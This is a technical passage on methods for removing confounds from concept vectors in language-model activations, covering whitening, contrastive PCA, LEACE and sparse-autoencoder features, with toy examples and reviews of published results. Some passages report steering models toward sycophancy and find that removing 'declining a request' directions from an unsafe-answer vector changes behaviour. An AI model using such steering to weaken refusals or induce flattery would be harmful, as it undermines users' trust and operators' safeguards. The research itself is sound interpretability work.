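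The filter has a large weight on B only to cancel noise, but steering along the filter would lower B by as much as it raises A. If B represents the length of the text, for example, steering would change the model's representation of text length along with the concept, and half of the vector's squared norm would go into that side effect.

The pattern that belongs to a filter w points along Σw. For w = Σ⁻¹v this gives

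Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹v = v

so the pattern for the whitened filter is the difference of means itself. That suggests detecting with Σ⁻¹v and steering with v. The advice assumes that v is free of confounds, however, since v is the pattern of everything that differs between the two sets of texts. In the running example the whitened vector would be the better steering direction as well, because the contamination lies along noisy axes and the axes vary independently. Real activations have correlated dimensions, so it makes sense to try both vectors at the same length.

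### Contrastive principal components

The methods so far start from a difference of means. Contrastive PCA ignores the means and compares variances. Abid and colleagues introduced it in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017). It takes a target set, here the concept texts, and a background set that shares the unwanted variation, and finds the unit vector u that maximises

uᵀ(C_T − αC_B)u

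where C_T and C_B are the covariance matrices of the two sets. The answer is the leading eigenvector of C_T − αC_B, the direction along which that matrix gives the largest value. The number α sets the penalty for background variance. At α = 0 the method is ordinary PCA on the target. At very large values it amounts to PCA on the target after removing every direction in which the background varies, as *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (2021) points out.

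Suppose the concept texts have variances of 100, 4 and 10 on the three toy axes. The third is high because some texts express the concept more strongly than others. With neutral text as the background and α = 1, subtracting the background variances leaves 0, 0 and 9, so contrastive PCA finds the concept axis exactly. The style confound does not affect the result because it moved every concept text by the same 4 units, which adds no variance. A principal component has no preferred sign, but we can use the difference of means to choose one.

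A small difference in generic variance between the two sets can make the method fail. If the concept texts had a variance of 110 on axis 1 instead of 100, the differences would be 10, 0 and 9, and the method would return the generic axis. With 50 texts in each set, sampling error alone would push the estimated difference on axis 1 above 9 more than a third of the time, assuming normal distributions. The method also fails when all the concept texts express the concept equally strongly, because the concept then adds no variance. It can also return a confound that varies more among the concept texts than in the background.

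A larger α protects against small mismatches, but nobody has a reliable way to set it. *DPCA* (2017) states that there is no rule of thumb. *Network Comparison with Interpretable Contrastive Network Representation Learning* (2020) describes Abid and colleagues' semi-automatic procedure, which selects values by clustering. *An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2022) reports that values above 1 often work better in practice, although α = 1 should be right if signal and noise are uncorrelated. With a large α and few background texts, the method favours directions in which the background shows no variation only because the sample was small.

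### A ratio instead of a difference

One can divide the variances instead of subtracting them. In the toy model, the ratios of target to background variance are 1, 1 and 10. Raising the target variance on axis 1 to 110 increases its ratio only to 1.1, so the concept axis still has by far the largest ratio.

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, used this ratio to separate meaning from wording. They built 1,400 groups of sentences, each around one question, such as what the official language of France is. Every group has 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning, half of them on the same topic (the national currency of France) and half on another (the longest river in South America). For each sentence they recorded how far the last token's activation moved from that of the original question. If S_m is the covariance of the moves that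 change the meaning and S_w that of the moves that change only the wording, they solved

S_m u = λ(S_w + εI)u

The solutions with the largest λ are directions along which activations change a lot with meaning but little with wording. The small number ε is needed, like the blending in whitening, because there are far fewer paraphrases than dimensions.

They compared the resulting subspaces with those from contrastive PCA and ordinary PCA, using the same number of directions and held-out sentences. The upper rows of the table show how much of the squared distance between group centres falls outside the subspace. Lower is better in these rows because the centres differ in meaning. The last row shows how often they could use the subspace to identify which of several models an activation came from.

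| Measure | Ratio method | Contrastive PCA | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning outside the subspace, Llama, layer 1 | 0.3% | 3.2% | 73.2% |
| Meaning outside the subspace, Llama, layer 16 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 96.9% |
| Meaning outside the subspace, ambiguous sentences, layer 3 | 2.3% | 7.2% | 11.7% |
| Accuracy at identifying the model | 95.45% | 89.33% | 86.08% |

Most of the improvement over PCA in the Llama rows comes from using a background set. Dividing improves the figures further, but that gain is harder to interpret. Each subspace comes from ten paraphrases and ten changed sentences, so S_w is zero along thousands of directions, where the ratio depends only on ε. With a small ε, the method is close to contrastive PCA with a very large α, so part of the gap may be due to the α used in the comparison.

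A low figure in the upper rows also shows that the subspace contains the differences in meaning, but not that it excludes differences in wording. To test this, Dasgupta and colleagues ran a swap test in nine models. They replaced one part of an activation with the same part from another sentence and measured the change in the model's next-token predictions using KL divergence (0 for identical predictions). Replacing the part inside the subspace gave a divergence of 0.03–0.05 when the other sentence was a paraphrase and 0.34–0.43 when it had a different meaning from the same group. This is good evidence that the subspace is selective for meaning.

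The remainder, which should contain only wording, did not behave like noise. Replacing it gave 0.12–0.15 with paraphrases and 0.11–0.14 with changed meanings. Dasgupta and colleagues think the remainder retains some meaning. Wording may also affect the next token directly, since "identify the language" and "which language" suit answers that begin differently. Either way, deleting the "nuisance" part of an activation would change the model's output.

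The study provides less evidence about single concepts. Each subspace captures general meaning related to one question in synthetic sentences, and Dasgupta and colleagues don't claim that one projection works for all questions. Identifying a model is also a very different task from checking that a fear vector represents fear.

### Erasing a labelled confound

When a researcher knows the confound and can label it, for example by marking each text as plain or ornate, it is possible to remove that confound specifically. Belrose and colleagues introduced the standard method, least-squares concept erasure, in *LEACE* (2023). It edits every activation x with the formula

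r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the mean activation. W whitens the activations, so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result removes what the labels can predict linearly.

With a yes-or-no label, the formula reduces to something simpler. Let δ be the difference between the mean activations of the two labelled groups, and let Σ now be the covariance of all the activations. Then

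r(x) = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The fraction uses the filter Σ⁻¹δ to estimate how much of the confound is in x, and the edit subtracts that amount along the pattern δ. Because LEACE measures the confound along one direction and removes it along another, it is an oblique projection rather than an orthogonal one.

After the edit the two groups have the same mean activation, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess under any convex loss, which includes the usual losses. A linear classifier's score for a group's mean activation equals its average score over the group. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over individual texts is at least as large as the loss at the average score. The classifier therefore can't do better on the texts than on the group means, and when those means are identical, it can't do better than a constant guess. Conversely, if no linear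 classifier can beat a constant guess, the means must be equal.

LEACE is the edit that makes the class means equal with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. According to *MidSteer* (2026), ablating a direction is a special case of LEACE, and it is the smallest possible edit when the activations have zero mean and equal variance in every direction. Activations in which PC1 holds over 90% of the variance are far from meeting the equal-variance condition.

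We can clean a concept vector v by recomputing it from the edited activations or by applying the same linear edit to v. In the toy model, if plain and ornate neutral texts differ by δ = (0, 4, 0), the edit turns (2, 4, 3) into (2, 0, 3). Style-matched references gave the same vector but required writing new texts. The edit leaves the generic part, which whitening can shrink.

The labels must vary separately from the concept. If every ornate text expresses the concept and no plain text does, δ equals v, and erasing "style" erases the whole vector. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses SPLINCE, a variant that removes the confound while preserving the covariance between the activations and a label one wants to keep. This can help protect a trained classifier, but it would not remove the confound from a difference of means. The covariance with a yes-or-no concept label points along v, so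 preserving it leaves v unchanged.

For a yes-or-no label, LEACE removes at most one direction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a score can still rank one group above the other when their means are equal. Suppose every plain text scores 0, while 90% of ornate texts score −1 and 10% score 9. Both groups average 0, but a plain text outranks an ornate one 90% of the time. Nonlinear classifiers can also exploit such differences.

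### Deconfounding document embeddings

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of LEACE on confounds in text. It studies document embeddings, single vectors that a model assigns to whole texts so that similar texts lie close together. In a mixed collection, these embeddings often group texts by source or language instead of content. Fan, Sachan and colleagues labelled each document with its source or language, used LEACE to erase that label from the embeddings, and tested ten embedding models.

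Retrieval improved greatly where the confound was strong. One test was to find the Italian version of a German summary of a Swiss court decision. With E5-large, the nearest document was the right one in 18% of cases before erasure and 83% after. With MiniLM, a small model without the same multilingual training, the share rose only from 0.3% to 2.3%, so erasing the language doesn't create a shared representation of content where there was little to begin with. Clusters of congressional bills and newspaper articles also matched human topic labels better in all ten models.

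Fan and colleagues also compared LEACE with deleting PC1, which needs no labels. The table shows how often the nearest document was the correct match when they paired summaries of US Supreme Court cases from Wikipedia with those from LexisNexis, a legal database.

| Embedding model | Unedited | LEACE | PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.231 | 0.313 | 0.231 |
| GIST-large | 0.305 | 0.414 | 0.300 |
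| MXB-large | 0.249 | 0.376 | 0.321 |
| E5-base | 0.188 | 0.341 | 0.344 |

Deleting PC1 works as well as LEACE in E5-base, presumably because PC1 encodes the source there. Deleting it doesn't help in MiniLM and GIST-large, so PC1 must mostly encode something else in those models. Across the matching tasks, LEACE helped more where PC1 held a larger share of the variance (correlation 0.79).

The methods differed most on new data. When Fan and colleagues fitted LEACE on one collection and applied it to five unrelated legal search tasks, scores changed by at most about 0.02. Deleting the original collection's PC1 from the new embeddings lowered performance drastically.

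These results are strong for a labelled confound, but they have limits. LEACE did not help with English news articles from dozens of sources, many with only a handful of articles. Fan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which erasing information about a text's language gave mixed results for multilingual search. Document embeddings come from models trained to compare texts, so the gains may not be as large for activations inside a chat model.

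### Removing components of the shifts

Two further methods require only the data used to compute the concept vectors, not a neutral corpus or confound labels. Both have appeared in work on emotion vectors, but they can also remove information the researcher wants to keep.

One method uses shifts, the differences between the activations for an emotional text and for its matched neutral partner. The mean shift is the concept vector. Shifts also vary between scenarios, and the leading components of this variation should represent topics and situations, which one can then project out.

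Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe a method of this kind, EmoVec, in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*. They had three chat models answer the same scenarios neutrally and with one of eight emotions, and computed the shift for each scenario. According to their equations, they then subtracted each emotion's mean shift, removed the leading principal components of what was left, and took the first principal component of the rest as the emotion vector.

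Taken literally, these equations remove the concept vector at the first step and leave only the variation between scenarios within one emotion. The code may well do something else. Yong and colleagues plot the cleaned shifts and find a separate cluster for each emotion, but under their equations the shifts for each emotion would average to about zero, so all the clusters would have the same centre.

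Steering with the vectors increased emotional intensity. In Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o's average intensity rating rose from 69.5 to 84.2 on a scale from 0 to 100 at the highest steering strength, while similarity in meaning to the unsteered answers fell to 0.80. But the main results compare steering with no steering, so they don't measure how much the cleaning contributed.

A safer version would keep the mean shift and remove only the leading components from it. This could still delete the concept, because emotional intensity also varies between scenarios. In the toy model, suppose that matching the pairs gives them a correlation of 0.9 on the generic and style axes, while the concept axis has variances of 10 and 1 on the two sides of the pairs and no correlation between them. The shifts then have variances of 20, 0.8 and 11 on the generic, style and concept axes, so removing two components deletes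 the concept. With a correlation of 0.95, the variances are 10, 0.4 and 11, and removing a single component deletes it. Better matching increases this risk because it leaves intensity as the main source of variation in the shifts.

### Projecting out sibling concepts

Vectors for several emotions often point in similar directions, and one response is to make each of them perpendicular to all the others. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the sibling vectors, then

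vᵢ′ = vᵢ − QQᵀvᵢ

This works well if the siblings share only unwanted content, such as a common offset or the general style of the stories. If they share meaning, the projection removes that too.

Suppose that fear is at (3, 1) on axes of unpleasantness and agitation, and sadness is at (3, −1). Removing the sadness direction from the fear vector leaves (0.6, 1.8), which is mostly agitation. An excited, happy text at (−2, 3) projects further onto this new vector (2.2) than a fearful text at (3, 1) does (1.9), although its projection onto the original fear vector was negative. Removing the sadness direction therefore makes the vector better at distinguishing fear from sadness but useless for distinguishing fear from excitement.

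Subtracting the sibling mean first makes things worse. The centered vectors sum to zero, so each one lies in the span of the others, and projecting out all its siblings leaves only rounding error. Rescaling the result to length 1 would hide this, so its length is worth checking before rescaling.

### Matching the method to the data

The choice of method depends mainly on the available texts and labels. Some methods combine well. For example, LEACE can remove a known confound, and whitening can then reduce the noise for a detector.

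| What the researcher has | Method | Calculation | Suitable when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text, with a few dominant components | Neutral projection | v − UUᵀv | the leading components don't represent the concept | deletes a concept that varies in neutral text |
| Neutral text, enough to estimate variances | Whitening | Σ_reg⁻¹v | the vector will serve as a detector | keeps confounds that vary little in neutral text |
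| Confound labels | LEACE | subtract the confound along δ | the confound varies separately from the concept | erases the concept along with the confound |
| A background set with the same unwanted variation | Contrastive PCA | leading direction of C_T − αC_B | the concept varies in strength among the target texts | returns a generic direction if α or the match is slightly off |
| The same, when small mismatches are likely | Ratio of variances | leading solution of C_T u = λ(C_B + εI)u | the background sample is large | favours directions that the background sample missed |
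| Matched pairs only | Removal of shift components | mean shift minus its leading components | the concept is about equally strong in all pairs | deletes the concept's intensity |
| Vectors for sibling concepts | Projecting out siblings | v − QQᵀv | the siblings share only unwanted content | deletes shared meaning, or everything after subtracting the sibling mean |

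## Finding or cleaning a concept direction with sparse dictionary features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) pretrained on activations from general text provides a long list of candidate directions. A researcher can take one of them as the concept vector, rebuild an existing vector from a few of them, or use the list to find out what a vector contains.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small neural network trained on the activations of one layer of a language model. Its first part, the encoder, turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero:

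a = σ(W·h + b)

W is a matrix of weights and b a list of offsets called the encoder bias. The function σ enforces sparsity by setting small or negative values to zero. The second part, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from the few numbers that remain:

ĥ = b₀ + a₁·d₁ + a₂·d₂ + … + a_M·d_M

Each entry j is a feature. The number aⱼ is its activity on this token, the vector dⱼ is its direction, and b₀ is a constant. An SAE for Llama-3.1-8B can have 131,072 features, but the model's activations have only 4,096 dimensions, so the feature directions can't all be perpendicular to each other, as principal components are.

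Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives a common version:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + β·(|a₁| + … + |a_M|)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, so the SAE has to rebuild each activation with little feature activity. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists several variants. Two of the most common are TopK, which keeps only the k largest activities, and JumpReLU, which zeroes any activity below a threshold learned for each feature.

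A feature's encoder weights are a filter, and its decoder direction is the matching pattern. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) therefore uses decoder directions to represent concepts. A detector would normally use the feature's activity aⱼ, and steering would use its decoder direction dⱼ.

Four features are enough for the running example, with b₀ = (50, 0, 0) and σ replacing negative values with zero:

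| Feature | Activity before σ | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| generic, above average | x₁ − 50 | (1, 0, 0) |
| generic, below average | 50 − x₁ | (−1, 0, 0) |
| style | x₂ | (0, 1, 0) |
| concept | x₃ | (0, 0, 1) |

Axis 1 needs two features because activities can't be negative. The other axes would also need a second feature, but leaving those out keeps the example short. The average concept text, (52, 4, 3), has activities of 2, 0, 4 and 3, and the decoder rebuilds it exactly.

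Training doesn't label the features, so a language model usually reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. The website Neuronpedia publishes many of these labels. According to *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for concept detection and steering, such labels are often shallow. They also describe only what activates a feature, which may differ from how the feature affects the model's output.

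### Why a feature might be cleaner than a difference of means

The case for SAEs rests on sparsity. Suppose that some passages in general text have only the toy style, (0, 4, 0), some have only the concept, (0, 0, 3), and some have both, (0, 4, 3), all measured from the mean. A dictionary with one feature for style and one for the concept can rebuild every passage with at most two active features. A dictionary with a style feature and a mixed feature along (0, 4, 3) can't rebuild the concept-only passages, because it would have to subtract style and feature activities can't be negative. Training therefore favours separate features without anyone having to choose a reference set.

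The argument fails if the concept and the style always occur together in the training corpus. The mixed feature then reconstructs those passages with an activity of 5, whereas separate features need activities of 4 and 3, which sum to 7, so the loss is lower with the mixed feature. The training corpus therefore acts as a hidden reference set, because the SAE can separate only what varies separately in it. Rare concepts may get no feature of their own, since leaving them out adds little reconstruction error.

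A large dictionary might contain one feature for the concept, one for another property, and a mixed feature for the two together. A passage with both properties would activate the mixed feature but not the concept feature. This resembles a known failure called feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one in some cases the general one should cover. The concept feature may therefore detect the concept poorly even if its direction is clean.

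Choosing a feature introduces a second baseline. With tens of thousands of candidates, researchers usually compare each feature's activity on concept texts and on other texts, which brings back the confounds of that comparison. In the toy model, choosing by separation score picks the concept feature, but it picks the style feature if neutral text varies a lot along the concept axis.

Sampling noise and small confounds always tilt a difference of means slightly. Choosing a feature from an already trained dictionary has the advantage that they can't change the feature's direction, though they can still lead a researcher to choose the wrong feature.

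### Taking one feature as the concept vector

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the concept texts and the reference texts through the model and the encoder.
2. Summarise each feature's activity on each text, for example by the share of tokens on which it is active.
3. Score every feature by how well this summary separates the two sets.
4. Read unrelated texts on which the best few features are active, and discard features that respond to something else.
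5. Use the chosen feature's activity for detection and its decoder direction for steering.

*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark on recovering concepts from activations, scores features with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between yes-or-no predictions and labels on a scale from −1 to 1. It tries nine activity thresholds for each feature and keeps the best score. In its experiments, combining several selected features worked slightly better overall than using them one at a time, so a single feature may not cover a whole concept.

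Jørgensen and Hansen's rule puts more weight on specificity. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity predicts a tag. Their score is a modified F1:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + c·FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts on which the feature is active often enough to count, FP is the number of untagged posts on which it is active that often, and FN is the number of tagged posts it misses. In the ordinary F1 score, c = 1. Here c depends on how common the tag is, so that every tag is scored as if it appeared on one post in a thousand. For a tag that really appears on 1% of posts, c is about 10, so one false alarm counts as much as ten misses. Jørgensen and Hansen chose this setting because it worked well, and suggest that it helps because users often leave out tags for topics they mention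 only in passing.

This design is also good for purity because the posts with and without a tag come from the same forum, so they share much of their format and general subject. A feature for "sounds like a forum post" would be active on both and score badly. The comparison doesn't remove confounds within a forum, such as questions on one topic being longer than the others.

Labelled selection also works without an SAE. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) used 600 labelled texts to choose the best single feature for each class from dictionaries of 1,024 features, and tested the choices on 1,200 other texts. It selected and tested coordinates from a singular value decomposition, which involves no sparse training, in the same way. The SVD coordinates had a higher AUROC in all 18 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.18. The comparisons cover only nine model-task pairs, and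 the two candidate lists differed in size. They are still a reason to test a simple baseline before attributing a detector's performance to the SAE. They don't show which directions were purer, because the test texts may have had the same confounds as the texts used for selection.

### Rebuilding a difference of means

The second use starts with a difference of means and tries to keep only its relevant parts. Any activation equals its reconstruction plus an error e, so averaging over the concept texts and the reference texts and subtracting gives

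v = Δ₁·d₁ + Δ₂·d₂ + … + Δ_M·d_M + (e_C − e_R)

Here Δⱼ is the average activity of feature j on the concept texts minus its average on the reference texts, and e_C and e_R are the average errors. The constant b₀ cancels. The equation is exact even if the SAE is poor. To clean v, one can keep the terms for features that belong to the concept and drop the rest. In the toy model, that means keeping 3·(0, 0, 1) and dropping the generic and style terms.

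Dropping the SAE's error term removes whatever the SAE failed to represent, which may include part of the concept, but keeping it leaves an unexplained part in the vector.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, keep everything and amplify the features they select. They score each feature by

s = |average on positive texts − average on negative texts| / (sum of its variances in the two sets)

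and multiply the activities of the k highest-scoring features by a factor m between 10 and 100. They leave the other features unchanged, add the reconstruction error back and compute the concept vector from the edited activations. In the notation above, the difference of means becomes

v′ = v + (m − 1)·(the sum of Δⱼ·dⱼ over the selected features)

so the method never removes noise. It makes the noise small compared with the selected part.

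If the activities in the toy model follow the axes, the scores are 2/200 = 0.01 for generic variation, 4/8 = 0.5 for style and 3/2 = 1.5 for the concept. With k = 1 and m = 10, the vector becomes (2, 4, 30), and its cosine with the concept axis rises from 0.56 to 0.99. With k = 2, the rule also amplifies style, so the vector becomes (2, 40, 30) and the cosine is 0.60.

The rule penalises noisy features, so it can miss a confound that is steady within each set. If style had a variance of only 0.25 within each set, its score would be 8, the highest of the features. The cleaned vector with k = 1 would then be (2, 40, 3), with a cosine of 0.07. Dividing by variances instead of standard deviations also favours weak features. If two features separate the texts equally well but one's activations are a tenth as large, the weaker one scores ten times as high.

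Zhao and colleagues tested the method on six behaviours in two models, with 50 prompts per behaviour. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each answer showed the behaviour. The success rate is the share of answers that showed it with steering minus the share that showed it without steering. The table gives the rates for difference-of-means vectors.

| Behaviour | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, cleaned | Gemma-2-2B, original | Gemma-2-2B, cleaned |
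|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18% | 24% | 0% | 2% |
| Accepting correction | 28% | 30% | 6% | 8% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 12% | 18% | 10% | 14% |
| Positive product reviews | 38% | 44% | 12% | 12% |
| Left-leaning political speech | 20% | 36% | 16% | 16% |
| Positive tweets | −2% | 2% | 10% | 8% |

Zhao and colleagues claim gains of 4–16%, but one of the Llama gains is 2 points, which is a single prompt, and the changes in Gemma range from −2 to +4 points. Across all six behaviours, cleaning added 20 successes in 300 prompts in Llama and 3 in 300 in Gemma. For Llama, they tried seven values of k and five of m, settings that the original vectors don't have. They list no separate prompts for choosing these values. If they chose them on the test prompts, part of the gain could be luck from trying 35 combinations.

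They also amplified the features that the rule had not selected, and steering usually got worse. Because they multiplied these features by 20 to 100, this is weak evidence that the features were harmful in the original vector. Sometimes steering barely got worse, which they attribute to relevant features that the rule had missed. Both experiments measure how often a behaviour appears, so a vector that also produced an unwanted style could still score well.

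### Training a dictionary on the differences

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* trains a new, very small SAE on the differences between activations on positive and negative texts. In one experiment, the positive texts are answers to medical research questions, and the negative texts come from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers. Subtracting the Alpaca activations should cancel the generic behaviour of an assistant. In the other experiment, the positive texts are unsafe answers and the negative texts are safe ones.

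The method pairs each token's activation in a positive text with the most similar activation among the negative texts in the same batch, then subtracts one from the other. Similar activations often come from similar tokens, so this should cancel much of what belongs to the token itself and leave the difference in context. The SAE has 16 features, and about four are active for each difference. Its decoder has no constant term, so it rebuilds each difference only from feature directions.

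To label a direction, the researchers steer the model with it and ask another model how the answers changed. Judges then discard directions that are irrelevant, redundant or poorly described by their labels. In the medical experiment, the remaining directions in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B represented cell signalling, medical treatment, diseases, and describing a topic in terms of studies and findings. The last is largely a genre of writing, so someone who wanted a vector for medicine would probably want to remove it. The plain difference of means doesn't show that it is there.

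The paper measures consistency by steering the answers to 128 instructions, having a judge name the main concept that each answer gained, and averaging the similarity between those names. It applies the same test and filter to directions from a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the differences and to randomly chosen single differences. The table averages the reported scores over two layers in each of two models.

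| Directions | Medical answers | Unsafe answers | Number surviving the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.18 | 0.27 | not filtered |
| SAE features | 0.38 | 0.43 | 36 |
| SVD directions | 0.43 | 0.40 | 29 |
| Random single differences | 0.26 | 0.35 | 13 |

(For unsafe answers, the random differences have scores in only three of the four settings, because none survived in the other.)

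Part of the improvement comes from the filter, since even random differences score higher than the difference of means once a judge has discarded the bad ones. The SAE produces many more usable directions than random choice does. Its directions are not clearly more consistent than SVD's, though SVD started with twice as many candidates because each direction can point either way. On the unsafe answers, SAE features more often represented specific harms, while many SVD directions represented safety precautions or legal compliance.

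A larger dictionary also gives a finer breakdown. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, going from 16 to 128 SAE features increased the number of surviving directions from 7 to 33, while the number from SVD rose from 7 to 11. A second random seed gave a broadly similar but not identical list of concepts. With that seed, the SAE features were on average more consistent than the difference of means in every setting, including the one where they had been less consistent with the first seed.

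Consistency is closer to purity than a steering success rate is, but it isn't the same. One very consistent direction in Llama makes the model use the word "patients" often, yet would be a poor vector for medicine. The paper's best evidence that the breakdown into directions is real comes from an intervention. The difference of means for unsafe answers contained directions for declining a request, and removing them changed the model's behaviour, mainly in the earlier layers.

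### Listing what a vector contains

The third use is to audit a concept vector for confounds. If the largest terms in a "fear" vector belong to features for night-time, past tense and fear, the researcher knows to balance night-time and past tense in the next set of texts. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows that feeding the finished vector into the encoder and reading off the active features gives wrong answers for two reasons.

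A difference vector is much shorter than a normal activation and lacks the offset that all activations share. The encoder bias compensates for that offset, so when the offset is missing, the bias itself switches features on.

In the toy model, the "generic, below average" feature computes 50 − x₁, which is close to zero for a normal activation. For the raw concept vector (2, 4, 3), it computes 50 − 2 = 48, compared with 4 for the style feature and 3 for the concept feature. A reader of the audit would wrongly conclude that the vector mostly represents below-average generic variation, when its component on that axis is slightly above average. An all-zero vector would give 50. Scaling the concept vector up tenfold still gives a false reading of 50 − 20 = 30.

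Mayne and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to decompose a vector for willingness to be corrected, computed from 340 pairs of prompts in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. The most active feature had an activity of 95.0 for the vector and 89.1 for an all-zero input, and four of the five most active features were the same for both. Activations from ordinary text have a large negative component along the top feature's direction, which its encoder bias of 86.2 cancels. The vector lacked this component, and lengthening the vector didn't restore it.

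The other problem is that the encoder cannot output negative values, but Δⱼ is negative for features that are more active on the reference texts. An audit by direct encoding therefore hides the true contribution of these features. Among the features active on either side of the prompt pairs, 51.2% were more active on the negative side.

The encoder can also report a false component. One feature in the experiment was active on the negative prompts and not on the positive ones, so the vector points away from it. A second feature was rarely active on either set, but its cosine with the first was −0.82, so a vector pointing away from the first points partly toward the second. The encoder therefore listed the second feature as a component of the vector. A researcher who used that feature's label to interpret the vector would have been describing a feature that hardly appeared in the data.

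Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting one encoding from the other, which gives the Δⱼ of the equation above. Every input to the SAE is then a normal activation, and the differences can have either sign. They had not yet tested this, and they note that it introduces two reconstruction errors per pair instead of one. Another option is to train the dictionary on difference vectors, as *Disentangling Steering Vectors* does. Difference vectors are then its normal inputs, and it can learn a separate feature for a decrease. With this dictionary, reconstructions of the paper's rescaled difference-of-means vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals.

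A careful audit should also check how much of v the listed features explain. If the error term e_C − e_R is a large part of v, it could contain a confound that the list doesn't show. With 131,072 features, a test that wrongly flags 1% of them could also produce about 1,300 false differences. Producing the same list for two random halves of the reference texts shows roughly how large such differences are. The audit should also include reading the texts on which each listed feature is active, because the feature's label may be wrong.

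### AxBench and the reply

*AxBench* is the best-known test of these methods against simpler ones. It uses the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and takes its concepts from the published labels of SAE features, so each concept has its own feature. A method has to recognise texts that contain the concept in the detection task, and make the model include the concept while answering an unrelated instruction in the steering task. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept, fluency and instruction following, so an answer rated zero on any of them scores zero.

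| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, matched by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | |
| Word counts | 0.914 | |
| Prompting | | 0.894 |

Using labelled texts to choose the SAE feature closed 90% of the detection gap between the SAE and the difference of means. The SAE's failure at detection was therefore mostly due to labels that matched their features poorly, and the dictionary usually contained a feature that could separate the texts.

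The detection scores are much less informative about purity. The texts without the concept came from a different author model and from other genres than the texts with it, so a vector could score well partly by detecting the author or the genre. Word counts alone reached 0.914, even though the model that wrote the concept texts was instructed to avoid copying words from the concept's description. Such confounds help the difference of means on this test. They could also help the feature chosen with labelled texts, because the selection might favour a feature for the genre.

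For steering, the difference of means did better than the SAE feature, but both did badly compared with asking the model to include the concept. A low score could come from a contaminated direction, a badly chosen steering strength, or a clean feature that has little influence on the output, and the score alone doesn't show which.

In their reply, Jørgensen and Hansen steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with features chosen by the Stack Exchange procedure. They set the feature's activity to a fixed value α and kept the reconstruction error, which is equivalent to adding (α − aⱼ)·dⱼ to the activation. On several forums, the scores were about as high as those AxBench reported for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, and far above those it reported for SAEs. Prompting still did better. The procedure, which they had tuned on seven forums at one layer, also worked on the other forums and at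 a second layer.

They changed several things at once:

- They kept the 50 best pairs of a feature and a tag on each forum, instead of starting with a fixed list of concepts.
- The tags are simpler than the automatic labels, and scores for prompting rose too.
- They chose a separate strength for each feature, testing 20 values with cross-validation. By their account, AxBench used one strength for all features.
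- They used sparser SAEs, with about ten active features per token.

In their further tests, sparsity made little difference, as did their filter for features with a strong effect on the output. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels, so the improvement doesn't come only from simpler labels. *From Input to Output* (2026) also found that selection helps. It reused AxBench's steered answers for 500 concepts and had a language model judge which features were suitable for steering, based on descriptions of what activates them and how they affect the output. The average score varies with the number of features kept, and across the whole range this selection did 23% better than no selection. The score without selection was only 0.140, though, so the selected features still steered weakly.

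The reply shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well. It doesn't show that a researcher will find a vector for a particular concept, since a concept without a good feature never enters the top 50. It also doesn't show that SAE features steer better than a difference of means, because Jørgensen and Hansen took that baseline from AxBench and didn't recompute it for their own tags. Those tags raised the score for prompting and might have raised the baseline's score too. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same approach.

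Their evidence on purity is better than AxBench's because it is causal. A feature chosen for its activity on posts tagged "alcohol" made the model add a warning about drinking after it correctly answered how to say "good evening" in French. That would be unlikely if the feature only represented some incidental property of the forum. The answer scored 1.5 out of 2.

But the score doesn't measure unrelated changes unless they harm fluency or instruction following. Features for countries sometimes made the model write in the local language, and when a "Spain" feature produced a Spanish comment in code, the judge gave the output zero for the concept. A "training" feature filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", which suggests that the feature represents muscle growth and that the tag was too broad. In both cases the tag only partly matches the feature, so a researcher who relied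 on the tag would add something unintended to the model's output.

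## Checking the sparse dictionary itself for generic variance

An SAE trains on activations that still contain all their generic variation, and reconstructing that variation well lowers its loss, so some of its features mainly reconstruct PC1. These features can look like the most important ones in the dictionary, and they can bring the reconstruction score close to 100% even if the SAE misses a third of the variance outside PC1.

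### Important features that do not recur

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs at the middle layer of ten models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. For each model they trained up to five SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. They counted a feature as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some decoder direction in another run.
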